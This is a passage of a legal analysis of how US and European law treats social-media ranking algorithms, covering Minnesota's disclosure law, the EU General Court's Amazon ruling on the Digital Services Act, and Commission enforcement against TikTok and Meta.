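NetChoice sued the day before the law took effect. NetChoice compares ranking algorithms to the editorial decisions of traditional publishers, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*. NetChoice (2025) adds that the law compels companies to express views, takes their trade secrets without compensation, requires worldwide data and leaves important terms undefined. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, answered in the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* that companies had been testing addictive algorithms on Minnesotans "effectively in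 secret". The Congressional Research Service's survey of August 2026 records no ruling in the case, and NetChoice's page on the case lists nothing after the complaint.

The legislature has meanwhile kept the ranking disclosure and added to it. From July 2027, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* also requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages. The same act bars platforms from using personal information to build feeds for the accounts of children under 16. NetChoice has sued separately over Minnesota's mental-health warning labels, and Hoggard (2026), in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, reported in July 2026 that the label law was on hold.

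Vermont also requires some companies to disclose information about their recommender systems. In a related case, a federal trial court refused in March 2026 to block a California law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose their training data, and xAI has appealed. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a duty to disclose how a feed ranks posts.

### Four duties, from plain to hard

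A duty to publish the main ranking signals would probably survive. A statement that a platform ranks posts by predicted likes, comments and completed videos is factual, concerns the platform's own service and fits in a paragraph. Platforms already owe European users something similar, and the Eleventh Circuit allowed Florida to demand a similar disclosure of moderation standards. The platform's best objection is that ranking is like newspaper editing. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), a libel case, the Supreme Court remarked that no law could open the editorial process to official examination merely for some general public benefit. A court that regards ranking as editing in the full sense could see even a list of signals as an inquiry into how editors think. But courts have not taken that view of moderation policies, which are closer to editorial judgment than a list of predicted reactions is.

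It is less clear whether a state could require platforms to publish their ranking weights, although a weight is as factual as anything a company could disclose. A statement that a comment counts ten times as much as a like is true or false, and a platform can report it without defining hate speech. But platforms keep adjusting their weights, so the burden of keeping the published figures current could discourage experiments. Spammers could also use the figures. A company could separately claim that its weights are trade secrets. In 2002, a federal appeals court relied on trade-secret protection to strike down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. However, X voluntarily published new weights in August 2026, which makes it harder to argue that disclosure is ruinous.

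The state would also have to show how users benefit from knowing the weights. A user who learns that comments have a weight of 10 cannot tell which post will come first without the platform's predictions for her own account. A law requiring approximate weights once a year would have a better chance of being upheld than one requiring continuous updates, and a law requiring only the relative importance of each signal, as Minnesota's arguably does, would have a better chance still.

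Whether a state can demand a report on a feed's effects on minors depends on how it defines an effect. A duty to assess whether the feed harms teenagers' mental health would conflict with the ruling on the design code. It would also conflict with a federal trial court's decision on a Colorado law that made platforms tell minors about social media's impact on the developing brain. The court applied strict scrutiny because the required messages dealt with important social, political and scientific issues and were not commercial. A duty to report minutes of use after midnight, with and without autoplay, would require measurements and falls within the question about design features that the Ninth Circuit left open.

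Courts can block even a requirement to disclose only a number. SB 976 required companies to disclose how many minors use their platforms, and Judge Davila blocked that requirement at the end of 2024, as the Daily Journal's *US judge partially blocks California law restricting social media notifications to minors* reported. Silicon Republic's *California judge blocks parts of social media youth protection bill* quotes him questioning what publishing the number would achieve. A state therefore needs to connect each figure to something parents or users can do with it, without making platforms collect more data to produce it. In 2026 a federal trial court blocked an Arkansas requirement to give parents a dashboard of their children's use, because platforms would have had to gather age information from every visitor.

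A duty to report how much "harmful" content the ranking amplifies would almost certainly fail if the state named the harms, because it would differ from the California category report only in the statistic it required. Letting the company define harm would not help, because the design code did that and the court objected to making businesses form the opinion at all. The duty would also need a baseline, since a feed amplifies a post only in comparison with some other feed. The same platform might appear to promote quarrels when compared with a chronological feed and to suppress them when compared with a feed ranked by likes alone. If the state picked the baseline, it would be deciding what a neutral feed looks like.

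A state could instead ask how many views went to posts that the platform later removed under its own rules. That figure requires no new definition, and Minnesota's duty to report experiments takes the same approach. The requirement would probably qualify for review under *Zauderer* in the Second Circuit. It is less safe in the Ninth, because the court in *X Corp.* also objected to making a company convey how it had applied its policies on fraught subjects, and a total broken down by rule would convey that.

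### Pressure through reporting

Opponents of these laws argue that mandatory reports pressure platforms to change their feeds. They expect a company that must publish an embarrassing figure every six months to adjust its ranking until the figure improves. Under *Moody*, the state could not order that adjustment to get a better mix of opinions, so they argue that it should not be able to get the same result by requiring the report. NetChoice calls the Minnesota act a backdoor for such pressure, and the bill's history gives this claim some support. An early version, published by the Minnesota House (2024), would have specified what platforms' ranking systems must optimize. The enacted version dropped that requirement but kept a duty to explain how ranking treats quality and preferences. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press fears the same pressure on journalism, since New York's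 disclosure rules would also cover news organizations' websites.

The reply is that disclosure laws always work this way. Ohio wanted lawyers' clients to know about costs so that they could choose differently, and lawyers could be expected to respond. If the prospect of public criticism made a disclosure requirement unconstitutional, hardly any such requirement would be valid. The critics also have a right to speak. *X Corp.* partly supports each side. The court took the pressure into account, observing that a company would face a backlash however it moderated, but it refused to consider whether officials had intended that result.

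The reply is convincing when the pressure comes from readers, but weaker when it comes from the official who receives the report. Under the California law, an attorney general who thought a company had undercounted hate speech could have sued for misrepresentation, and the outcome would have depended on what counts as hate speech. The easiest way for a company to avoid such a suit would have been to adopt the attorney general's definition. Minnesota's attorney general could sue on similar grounds if he disputed a platform's account of how it judges quality. He would have much less room to do so if the platform only had to list its signals, because engineers could settle a dispute about the list by reading the code.

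## Does European law treat ranking as expression?

In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, accepted in a few sentences that the recommendations in Amazon's online shop are speech, but still upheld the rule before it. In the United States, platforms and states argue at length over whether a feed is speech, because the answer can decide the case.

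Amazon objected to Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, which requires an option without profiling for each recommender system. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That definition clearly covers estimating the probability that a particular user will comment on a post. Users who choose the alternative must get a ranking computed without such predictions, while everyone else can keep the personalized version.

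The definition of profiling is unclear in some cases. A feed that shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, seems to fall outside it, because the feed uses personal data (whom she follows) but predicts nothing about her. Yet the General Court described Article 38 as letting customers see products selected "without any reliance on the collection of their personal data", and that feed would not meet the description. The court did not have to resolve this, because Amazon was challenging the rule itself.

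The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, designated the Amazon Store as one of them in April 2023. Amazon did not dispute that it had enough users to qualify, but argued that the resulting duties violate five rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It asked the General Court to annul the decision, or at least to exempt it from Article 38 and from Article 39, which requires a public database of advertisements. The court dismissed the whole action on 19 November 2025.

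### Paragraphs 160 to 175

The judgment's section on freedom of expression concerns only Article 38. Amazon did not argue there that the Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks limit its expression, so the judges did not rule on that.

Amazon claimed that Article 38 interfered with its commercial expression by preventing it from offering customers the most relevant products. It also argued that the rule made it harder for independent sellers to promote their goods and did nothing to prevent systemic risks.

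The judges first confirmed that the right covers this sort of material. Article 11(1) of the Charter protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. It corresponds to Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Strasbourg court applies to a business's commercial information, including advertising. This was enough for the judges, who did not ask what Amazon conveys by recommending one kettle over another, or whether any person at Amazon chose the kettle. Judge Davila's ruling on California's feeds depended on the first question, and Justice Barrett's doubts about algorithms concern the second.

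The judges then rejected the claim about sellers because Amazon had not explained how a rule addressed only to platforms could restrict the way sellers present their products or advertisements. Someone who sells handmade lamps can still write the same description and buy the same advertisement. She may reach fewer buyers, because software that does not profile customers may be worse at finding people who would like her lamps, but the judges did not treat a smaller audience as a limit on her speech. Since they relied on Amazon's failure to explain, a seller or video-maker with evidence of lost reach could presumably try again.

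Amazon had more success with the claim about its own expression. Article 38 restricts how Amazon may present products on its site when a customer chooses the alternative, so the judges held that the rule interferes with marketplaces' freedom of expression and information. They then considered whether the EU could justify the interference.

Nobody disputed that the limit had a basis in law. The judges also found that it left the essence of the right intact, because Article 38 lets Amazon offer a profiled option and present products as it likes in the unprofiled one. There, it could rank products by sales, price or its staff's preferences.

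The judges relied on consumer protection as the rule's aim. Earlier in the judgment, they had reasoned that the option strengthens consumers' rights by letting them express a choice about what the shop offers them. This is close to circular, since the stated benefit is the choice that the rule itself creates. The judges did not identify any injury to shoppers from personalized product recommendations. An American court would probably have asked for one, as the court that blocked Louisiana's ban on targeted advertising to minors did.

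The judges turned last to proportionality. Citing Strasbourg case law, they noted that authorities have some latitude in deciding whether a social need justifies limiting expression, and that this latitude is particularly important in commercial matters and in a field as changeable as advertising. Lawmakers had weighed the platforms' commercial expression against consumer protection, and were entitled to conclude, within their "broad discretion", that consumers should have an option not based on profiling.

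Amazon also argued that the advertising database and researchers' access to data would breach confidentiality, and the judges examined this claim much more thoroughly than the one about expression. They asked whether the duties were suitable, whether a less intrusive measure would work equally well, and whether the burden outweighed the aim. On expression, they did not look for a milder measure. But Amazon does not seem to have proposed one there, and it is hard to think of a milder rule that would still let a shopper see recommendations without being profiled.

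### Regional advertisements on national television

The judges took their account of commercial expression from *Fussl*, a 2021 case about television advertising. Fussl, an Austrian fashion retailer, wanted to advertise only in Bavaria on the German channel ProSieben. German law barred national channels from limiting advertisements to one region, to reserve regional advertising income for local and regional broadcasters, who add to the variety of what people can watch. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the higher of the two Luxembourg courts, held that the ban interfered with the expression of both the advertiser and the channel, but that Article 11 of the Charter allowed it.

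The General Court's reasoning closely follows *Fussl*. The ban in that case left the essence of the right intact, partly because retailers could still reach Bavarians online and regional advertisements were only one source of income for the channels. Germany had wide latitude to decide that varied local media mattered more than the commercial interests of advertisers and national channels. Article 38 bans nothing, so it was always likely to be upheld on the same reasoning.

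But Fussl's arguments about the freedom to provide services across borders and the principle of equal treatment gave Germany more trouble. The Court of Justice told the German judges to check whether the ban was consistent, given that internet companies could freely aim advertisements at Bavaria, and whether a licensing scheme would restrict trade less. A later German ruling let national channels sell regional advertising from 2022, as ProSiebenSat.1's *Court decision paves way for regional advertising on national TV channels* announced. A company with a similar complaint might therefore do better with an economic argument than with one about expression, at least against a national law. Amazon was challenging an EU law, and the court applied an even more lenient test to that law when it considered Amazon's economic argument.

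### The freedom to conduct a business

Amazon focused mainly on Article 16 of the Charter, which protects the freedom to conduct a business, and the judges in Luxembourg spent about eighty paragraphs on it. Article 16 let Amazon object directly on grounds of cost and product quality. American platforms have no comparable right, because courts there uphold ordinary economic regulation on almost any rational ground, so platforms have to present such objections as claims about speech.

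The judges also accepted that the duties on very large platforms interfere with the freedom to conduct a business. A rule does so if it may cost a company a good deal, change how it organizes its work or require difficult technical solutions. But in a field where lawmakers make political, economic and social choices, a measure is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate", so Amazon could not win merely by showing that the EU might have adopted something less restrictive.

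Amazon argued that an online shop poses no systemic risk, since its advertisements and customer reviews are mostly about products. The judges noted that Amazon's advertising terms prohibit political campaigning and religious advocacy, among other things, and that Amazon did not deny that people might post such material. They took both points as support for the view that a marketplace can spread it. Amazon also argued that profiling helps small firms sell niche products, and that without it the shop would have to promote better-known brands. The judges replied that large firms can make niche products too, and that Amazon could let shoppers search by detailed criteria. They found that Article 38 could not harm consumers, because anyone who dislikes the unprofiled recommendations can switch back to the profiled ones.

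The judges relied on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013) for the idea that business freedom can be restricted so easily. Sky had bought the exclusive right to broadcast Europa League football in Austria. An EU directive required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news programmes, and to charge no more than the extra cost of giving them access to its signal. That cost was zero for the public broadcaster ORF, which had earlier agreed to pay Sky 700 euros a minute. The Court of Justice held that the freedom to conduct a business is open to a "broad range of interventions" in the public interest, and upheld the price cap.

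In *Sky Österreich*, freedom of expression supported the regulation. The Court of Justice weighed Sky's contractual freedom against the public's right to receive information and media pluralism, both protected by Article 11, and held that lawmakers could give the Article 11 interests priority. In American cases about feeds, the state usually opposes the speaker and must justify its rule. An EU legislature can present its rule as settling a conflict between two parties' rights, and judges then ask only whether it struck a fair balance. The General Court did not use *Sky Österreich* when it discussed Amazon's expression, but the case would help anyone defending Article 38 as applied to a news feed.

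### The interim ruling and the appeals

Article 38 continued to bind Amazon for most of the litigation. In July 2023 Amazon asked the president of the General Court to suspend the duty until judgment, and he refused in *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023). Amazon predicted that customers who opted out would see irrelevant products, blame the shop instead of their own choice, and leave for good. It estimated the damage at between 500 million and 3.8 billion US dollars. The president thought this harm uncertain, because customers would decide whether to opt out and Amazon could warn them of the consequences. He also reasoned that any loss would be financial, so Amazon could sue for compensation if it won. Amazon described the harm only as lost customers and sales, and did not claim that the duty would stop it from telling customers something.

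The president did suspend publication of the advertising database, because disclosure to competitors could not be undone. SCL's *Amazon’s request to suspend its obligation to make an advertisement repository* (2024) reported that the vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension in March 2024.

Both sides have appealed against the 2025 judgment. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February. The Commission appealed even though it had won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), it argues that the judges should not have let Amazon use a challenge to its own designation to attack certain provisions of the Act indirectly. If the Court of Justice agrees, it may decide the case without ruling on whether Article 38 limits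 anyone's expression, and the General Court's answer would then carry less weight.

Commentary has concentrated on what the judgment says about "systemic risk". In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression project describes the ruling's relevance for expression as indirect but significant, mainly because the judges clarified what that term means. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, responds to a critic of his own work on the same concept. For the law of ranking, though, the judges' finding of an interference with the platform's expression may matter most, because social networks can now quote it.

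### What Article 10 covers

EU judges must give Article 11 of the Charter the same meaning as Article 10 of the Convention, so the reach of the *Amazon* ruling depends partly on the European Court of Human Rights. That court has long held that Article 10 protects the means of sending and receiving information as well as its content. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), an electronics company wanted to show a Soviet television channel at a trade fair to demonstrate a satellite dish. The company had no message of its own and was trying to sell dishes, but the court held that Article 10 applied, because any restriction on the means of receiving information interferes with the right to receive it.

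Under that approach, a rule on how a feed delivers posts can engage Article 10 even if the rule ignores what the posts are about and the feed expresses nothing. The argument that a feed only reflects its users' preferences would therefore help a European government less than it helped California. This does not mean that a ranking is the platform's own opinion, and under *Autronic* governments can still try to justify the restriction.

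In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights went further and upheld a platform's right to refuse content. Its *Judgment concerning Russia* (2025), a short summary of *Google LLC and Others v. Russia*, describes two disputes. Google incurred heavy fines in Russia for leaving up political YouTube videos that the authorities considered unlawful, and for not restoring features of the YouTube channel of Tsargrad, a television outlet whose owner was under American and EU sanctions. The court found violations of Article 10. It held that forcing Google to host content against its will interfered with the negative side of free expression, the right not to express something, according to PILA's *ECHR Finds Russia Violated Google’s Right to Freedom of Expression* (2025).

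This is the nearest European equivalent to the American rule against compelled speech. *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia* (McGonagle, 2025) places the ruling in an emerging line of cases on online platforms' own freedom of expression. But the facts were extreme, and the dispute was about hosting rather than the order of a feed. The General Court did not cite the ruling in its passage on Amazon's expression, although the European Court of Human Rights had issued it four months earlier.

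In *Recommender systems, platform power and the case Google LLC and others*, Muraca (2026) warns that the reasoning used against Russia in the Google case could, if applied to liberal democracies, weaken the protection of users' expression against powerful platforms. Users already have little Strasbourg case law to rely on. In *Appleby v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a private shopping centre had turned campaigners away. The judges held that freedom of expression does not guarantee access to a particular forum unless the refusal prevents any effective exercise of the right or destroys its essence (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). Judge Darian Pavli, who agreed with the result in the Google case, wrote separately that a small-town mall of 1998 "is a long way from the YouTube of 2025", Courthouse News reported.

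### From a shop to a news feed

Judges who treat the ranking of products as expression can hardly deny the same status to the ranking of posts about an election. Amazon has stressed the difference between the two. It maintains that its shop sells goods and does not spread or amplify information or opinions, according to eucrim's *Designation of Amazon as VLOP Was in Line with Fundamental Rights*. This sits awkwardly with its claim to freedom of expression but does not contradict it, since commercial information is protected too. A social network that challenged Article 38 would have no reason to play down its part in public debate.

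The General Court's reasoning on the essence of the right would apply unchanged to a social network, which, like Amazon, may keep its profiled feed and design the non-profiled alternative as it pleases. But the court's reasoning on latitude relied on the freedom that states have in commercial matters, and would not carry over to news feeds. In *Wingrove v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights said there is little scope for restricting political speech or debate on questions of public interest. Judges reviewing a rule on news feeds would therefore have to assess for themselves whether it answers a pressing social need, and could not simply defer to the legislature.

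A government could reply that a network's ranking is still commercial expression because the company orders posts, even political ones, to keep people on the app and sell advertisements. A network would answer that its ranking affects which political arguments people encounter. Neither the EU Court of Justice nor the European Court of Human Rights seems to have settled whether a state's latitude to regulate ranking depends on the ranker's motive or on the material it ranks.

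I expect Article 38 would survive even with less latitude, based on two Strasbourg rulings on political advertising. In *VgT v. Switzerland* (2001), the court found a violation because Swiss authorities had kept an animal-welfare group's advertisement off television for being political. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, partly because Parliament had examined the ban closely and the group could campaign through other media. A general rule can therefore stand even when it burdens political speech directly. Article 38 burdens it far less, since it keeps no post off the platform, applies regardless of a post's subject and affects only users who choose the alternative.

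The aim would also be stronger for a news feed than for a shop. Amazon argued that a 2018 Commission paper on disinformation, which recommended giving users tools to find news sources with alternative viewpoints, had nothing to do with marketplaces. It would plainly be relevant to a social network. The EU could argue that an option not based on profiling serves users' right to receive information, which *Sky Österreich* allowed lawmakers to put ahead of a company's freedom. In the United States, Texas lost in *Moody* because it wanted to change the mix of viewpoints on platforms. European courts accept media pluralism as a legitimate aim, so a European government would not lose at that stage, though it would still have to show that its rule was proportionate.

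The *Amazon* judgment gives much less support to rules that go further than Article 38. A ban on profiled feeds, even one limited to minors, like California's, would remove the profiled option that the judges relied on when they found the essence of the right intact. An order to move a particular news channel up everyone's feed would resemble Russia's demands on behalf of Tsargrad more than the choice Article 38 gives shoppers. A democratic government with a better reason and moderate penalties might still justify such an order, but it could not rely on what the General Court said about product recommendations.

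## How far do Europe's risk duties reach into what is ranked?

The General Court never tested the DSA's risk duties against freedom of expression, although these duties can change a feed far more than Article 38's option of a feed without profiling. They can require a company to change the profiled feed for everyone who stays in it, and the European Commission judges whether the change is sufficient.

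### From explaining a feed to changing it

Article 27 is the mildest of the DSA's rules on ranking and applies to all online platforms except those run by small firms. A platform must tell users the main parameters of its recommender system, which criteria matter most, and why some count for more than others. X would have to say that it gives replies more weight than likes and explain why, but it could probably keep the actual weights secret. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, it must also let users switch between them directly from the place where the feed appears.

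Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Commission issued guidelines on this duty in July 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), by Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt, platforms should under these guidelines turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default and avoid exposing them to designs aimed mainly at engagement, such as endless scrolling. Platforms should also rank content more by what children explicitly ask to see than by what their behaviour suggests. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28.

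Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Under Article 34, these companies must assess four groups of risks every year: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence. They must consider how their recommender systems influence each risk. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce these risks, and lists adapting the recommender system as one such measure.

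Most of these risks can come from lawful speech. A misleading post about a candidate or a video about extreme dieting may be legal in every member state and still add to a risk that the company has to reduce. The company has no legal reason to delete such content, so the obvious remedy is to rank it lower.

The Commission's 2024 election guidelines, issued under Article 35, recommend that very large platforms make election disinformation less prominent, for example when fact-checkers have found a post false or when an account has repeatedly spread such material. A platform may choose other measures, but it should be able to show that they work equally well. Officials thus describe a category of posts that should lose reach, much of it lawful, although they do not pick the individual posts. In the United States, a binding rule with that aim would be content-based and would probably fail for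 the same reason as Texas's attempt to change the mix of opinion on platforms.

### Two kinds of finding against TikTok

The European Commission began its enforcement against feeds by targeting their design. In a press release of 6 February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender system, which it said put users into an "autopilot mode". It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and of relying on screen-time tools that users can easily dismiss. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

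In July the Commission made similar accusations against Meta. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) asks for a recommender system that is "less engagement-oriented". It doesn't specify which signals should replace engagement, so Meta would have to choose them.

Neither accusation depends on what anyone posts. A platform could turn off infinite scroll, for example, without classifying a single video.

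In the third case, the European Commission objected on 6 November 2026 that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok's feed supplies (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). It considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reported officials as saying that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before. Investigators deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips, which seem harmless until a user has watched hundreds of them.

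The officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and had not needed the exact algorithm. They concluded that TikTok's tools for breaking such sequences fail: refreshing the feed helps only briefly, tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, and "dispersion", TikTok's method of spacing out similar videos, does not work. They want TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on implicit signals such as how long they watch.

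The Commission presents this as a case about design and stresses that it does not want any video removed. The remedy fits that description, since a feed based on explicit requests would treat every subject alike. But the accusation depends partly on content, because the Commission first had to decide which subjects are harmful when repeated, and it would not have brought this case over repeated football videos. The Ninth Circuit raised much the same objection to the impact assessments in California's design code.

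Dispersion also depends on content, because software has to recognize videos about sadness before it can space them out. If TikTok responds by strengthening dispersion, a widow's videos about her first year alone may lose viewers although she has broken no rule. Ranking by users' explicit requests would treat her videos the same way as a football fan's, which is a good reason to prefer that remedy.

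The accusation that TikTok assessed the risk badly is easier to defend. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk report, in which TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even if each video is allowed. Yet TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also covers long hours of use and social comparison, and rated the risk remaining after its countermeasures as medium. That rating relied partly on how many videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so the removal figures cannot show whether it works. Isola proposes measuring how often, and for how long, users receive one harmful recommendation after another. Regulators could require companies to measure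 this without setting a limit on how many sad videos they may recommend.

TikTok could have run such a comparison. Martin notes that, according to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, the company kept about 10 percent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure.

### What the Commission has decided

All of these findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, but only in a final decision. The table shows the main steps involving recommender systems since 2024, based largely on the Commission's enforcement list, updated on 6 November 2026.

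| Service and date | Stage | Concern about recommendations | Does the concern depend on what items are about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, December 2024 | Inquiry open | Manipulation of the feed around elections | Partly: it concerns political content |
| X, January 2026 | Inquiry extended | Risks of the recommender system, including its move to Grok | Not yet clear |
| TikTok, February 2026 | Preliminary finding | Personalization as part of an addictive design | No |
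| Temu, May 2026 | Final decision, €200 million | Failure to assess how recommendations spread illegal products | Yes, illegal goods |
| Facebook and Instagram, July 2026 | Preliminary finding | Ranking too focused on engagement | No |
| TikTok, July 2026 | Preliminary finding | Posts by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts shown to any user | No, it depends on who posts |
| TikTok, November 2026 | Preliminary finding | Long runs of similar videos on sensitive subjects | Yes, lawful videos |

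The Commission has not yet issued a final decision on how a platform ranks lawful posts. Its decision against the online marketplace Temu comes closest. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults the company for not properly assessing how its recommender systems could amplify the spread of illegal products, but the investigation concerned dangerous chargers and baby toys. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million over illegal and counterfeit goods, and Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) mentions recommender systems among the things the Commission scrutinized. AliExpress had also made binding commitments in 2025, including to be more open about how its recommendations work. The €120 million fine on X in December 2025 concerned its paid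 verification marks, its advertising database and researchers' access to data, not its ranking.

The election cases have moved most slowly. The Commission opened its TikTok inquiry days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, following reports that a coordinated campaign had used TikTok to promote one candidate. None of the Commission's five preliminary findings against TikTok deals with that inquiry. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and extended it in January 2026 to cover X's duty to manage the risks of its recommender systems (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extension includes the effects of switching to a system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

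Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) criticizes the pace of enforcement, noting that TikTok has so far escaped far-reaching consequences and that the Commission could already intervene. Another part of the X investigation concerns sexualized images of children that users made with Grok. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) treats it as a test of the whole risk framework. She doubts that regulators will be able to enforce the Act against content whose harm people dispute if they cannot enforce it against plainly illegal images.

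The Commission is also seeking a more specific law, the KIDS Act, which it proposed in September 2026. The act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Like California's SB 976, it would regulate the data used to rank content, but it is milder because platforms could keep using engagement signals if they also used other signals.

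### The Dutch order for a lasting choice

Private groups can also enforce the DSA in national courts. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organization, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made their non-profiled feeds hard to find and kept returning users to the profiled version. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group in preliminary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases. It ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to preserve their choice when they close the app or move to another part of it. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

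The judge relied partly on the Act's ban on interfaces that distort people's ability to decide freely. An option that disappears whenever the app restarts gives users little control. The judge also thought the matter urgent because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission and EU regulators should handle such questions, not national courts.

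The order let Meta keep its profiled feed and did not favour any post, party or subject, so the General Court's reasoning on Article 38 would support the order with little change. The outcome also depended on the effort needed to use Meta's alternative feed, which a disclosure rule would not have addressed. Even a user who had read an accurate description of that feed would have had to find it and select it again each time.

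### Germany's rule for news

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among its sixteen states that took effect in November 2020, regulates ranking results more directly. It covers "media intermediaries", such as search engines and social networks, with at least a million monthly users in Germany. They must publish the central criteria by which they select and present content, including how they weight them. Intermediaries with a particularly strong influence on whether people notice journalistic content also may not discriminate against it.

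The treaty defines discrimination in two ways. A platform discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria, for or against an outlet, without an objective reason. This first test holds a company to its own rules, and resembles the disclosure duties that American appeals courts have been most willing to accept. A platform also discriminates if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder journalistic content. A regulator could apply the second test to the value function. If a heavy weight on comments pushed down careful reporting because such reporting starts fewer arguments, the regulator could ask whether the weight was unfair, even though the platform applied it to everyone.

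The treaty does not guarantee any outlet a place in the feed. Usually only an outlet that believes it has been wronged can complain to the German states' media authorities, which may act on their own only in obvious cases. These limits make the treaty narrower than Florida's protection for any "journalistic enterprise". German regulators opened a case under the treaty in December 2020, after Google began displaying a federal ministry's health information in prominent boxes. Publishers of health websites had complained, fearing that Google was favouring the government's pages over theirs. A Munich court stopped the arrangement in early 2021, but under competition law rather than the treaty.

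EU law may be a greater obstacle to the treaty than freedom of expression, because the DSA is meant to replace national requirements on the matters it covers. Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt, whose article concerns national age limits for social media, explain that the DSA leaves member states little room to pursue its aims through their own laws. They also cite a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought against Austria's media regulator. In that case, the Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot use an exception in EU law to impose general rules on a whole category of online services established in another member state. The German treaty sets general rules, and most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Germany can answer that the treaty has a different aim from the DSA, protecting media diversity, but Article 34 of the DSA already lists media freedom and pluralism among the rights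 at risk.

### Is this censorship by another route?

American officials have attacked the DSA as censorship, and PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* (2026) reports that their criticism has come with tariff threats. In July 2025 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee argued in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* that the Act pressures platforms to suppress lawful political speech, including Americans' speech, because companies tend to apply one set of content rules worldwide. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

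The critics' best evidence is a letter Breton sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton reminded him of X's duty to limit the amplification of harmful content and of the proceedings already open against the company. The Commission said it had not agreed to the timing or wording, and it took no action over the interview. Although the letter ordered nothing, a commissioner had linked a particular conversation with a presidential candidate to a law that carries large fines, and a company that wanted to avoid trouble could have ranked the interview lower in response.

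Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Digital Services Act's Red Line* (2024) that the Commission may require changes to how a service works but may not use the risk duties to create new rules against particular lawful content, which would have to come from parliaments. By that standard, the February finding against TikTok is well within the Commission's powers, and the November finding comes close to the limit, because the Commission's investigators, rather than legislators, chose the subjects.

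In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan objects that the duties themselves are too vague. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to foresee what it requires, and Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay or infinite scroll. Morgan notes that Article 35 lets the Commission publish guidelines on particular risks after public consultation, and that it has not done so for addictive design. It has issued such guidelines for elections. His objection is stronger against the demand to turn off autoplay than against a demand to change the ranking, because Article 35 names recommender systems and a very large platform can therefore foresee that the Commission will expect it to adapt one.

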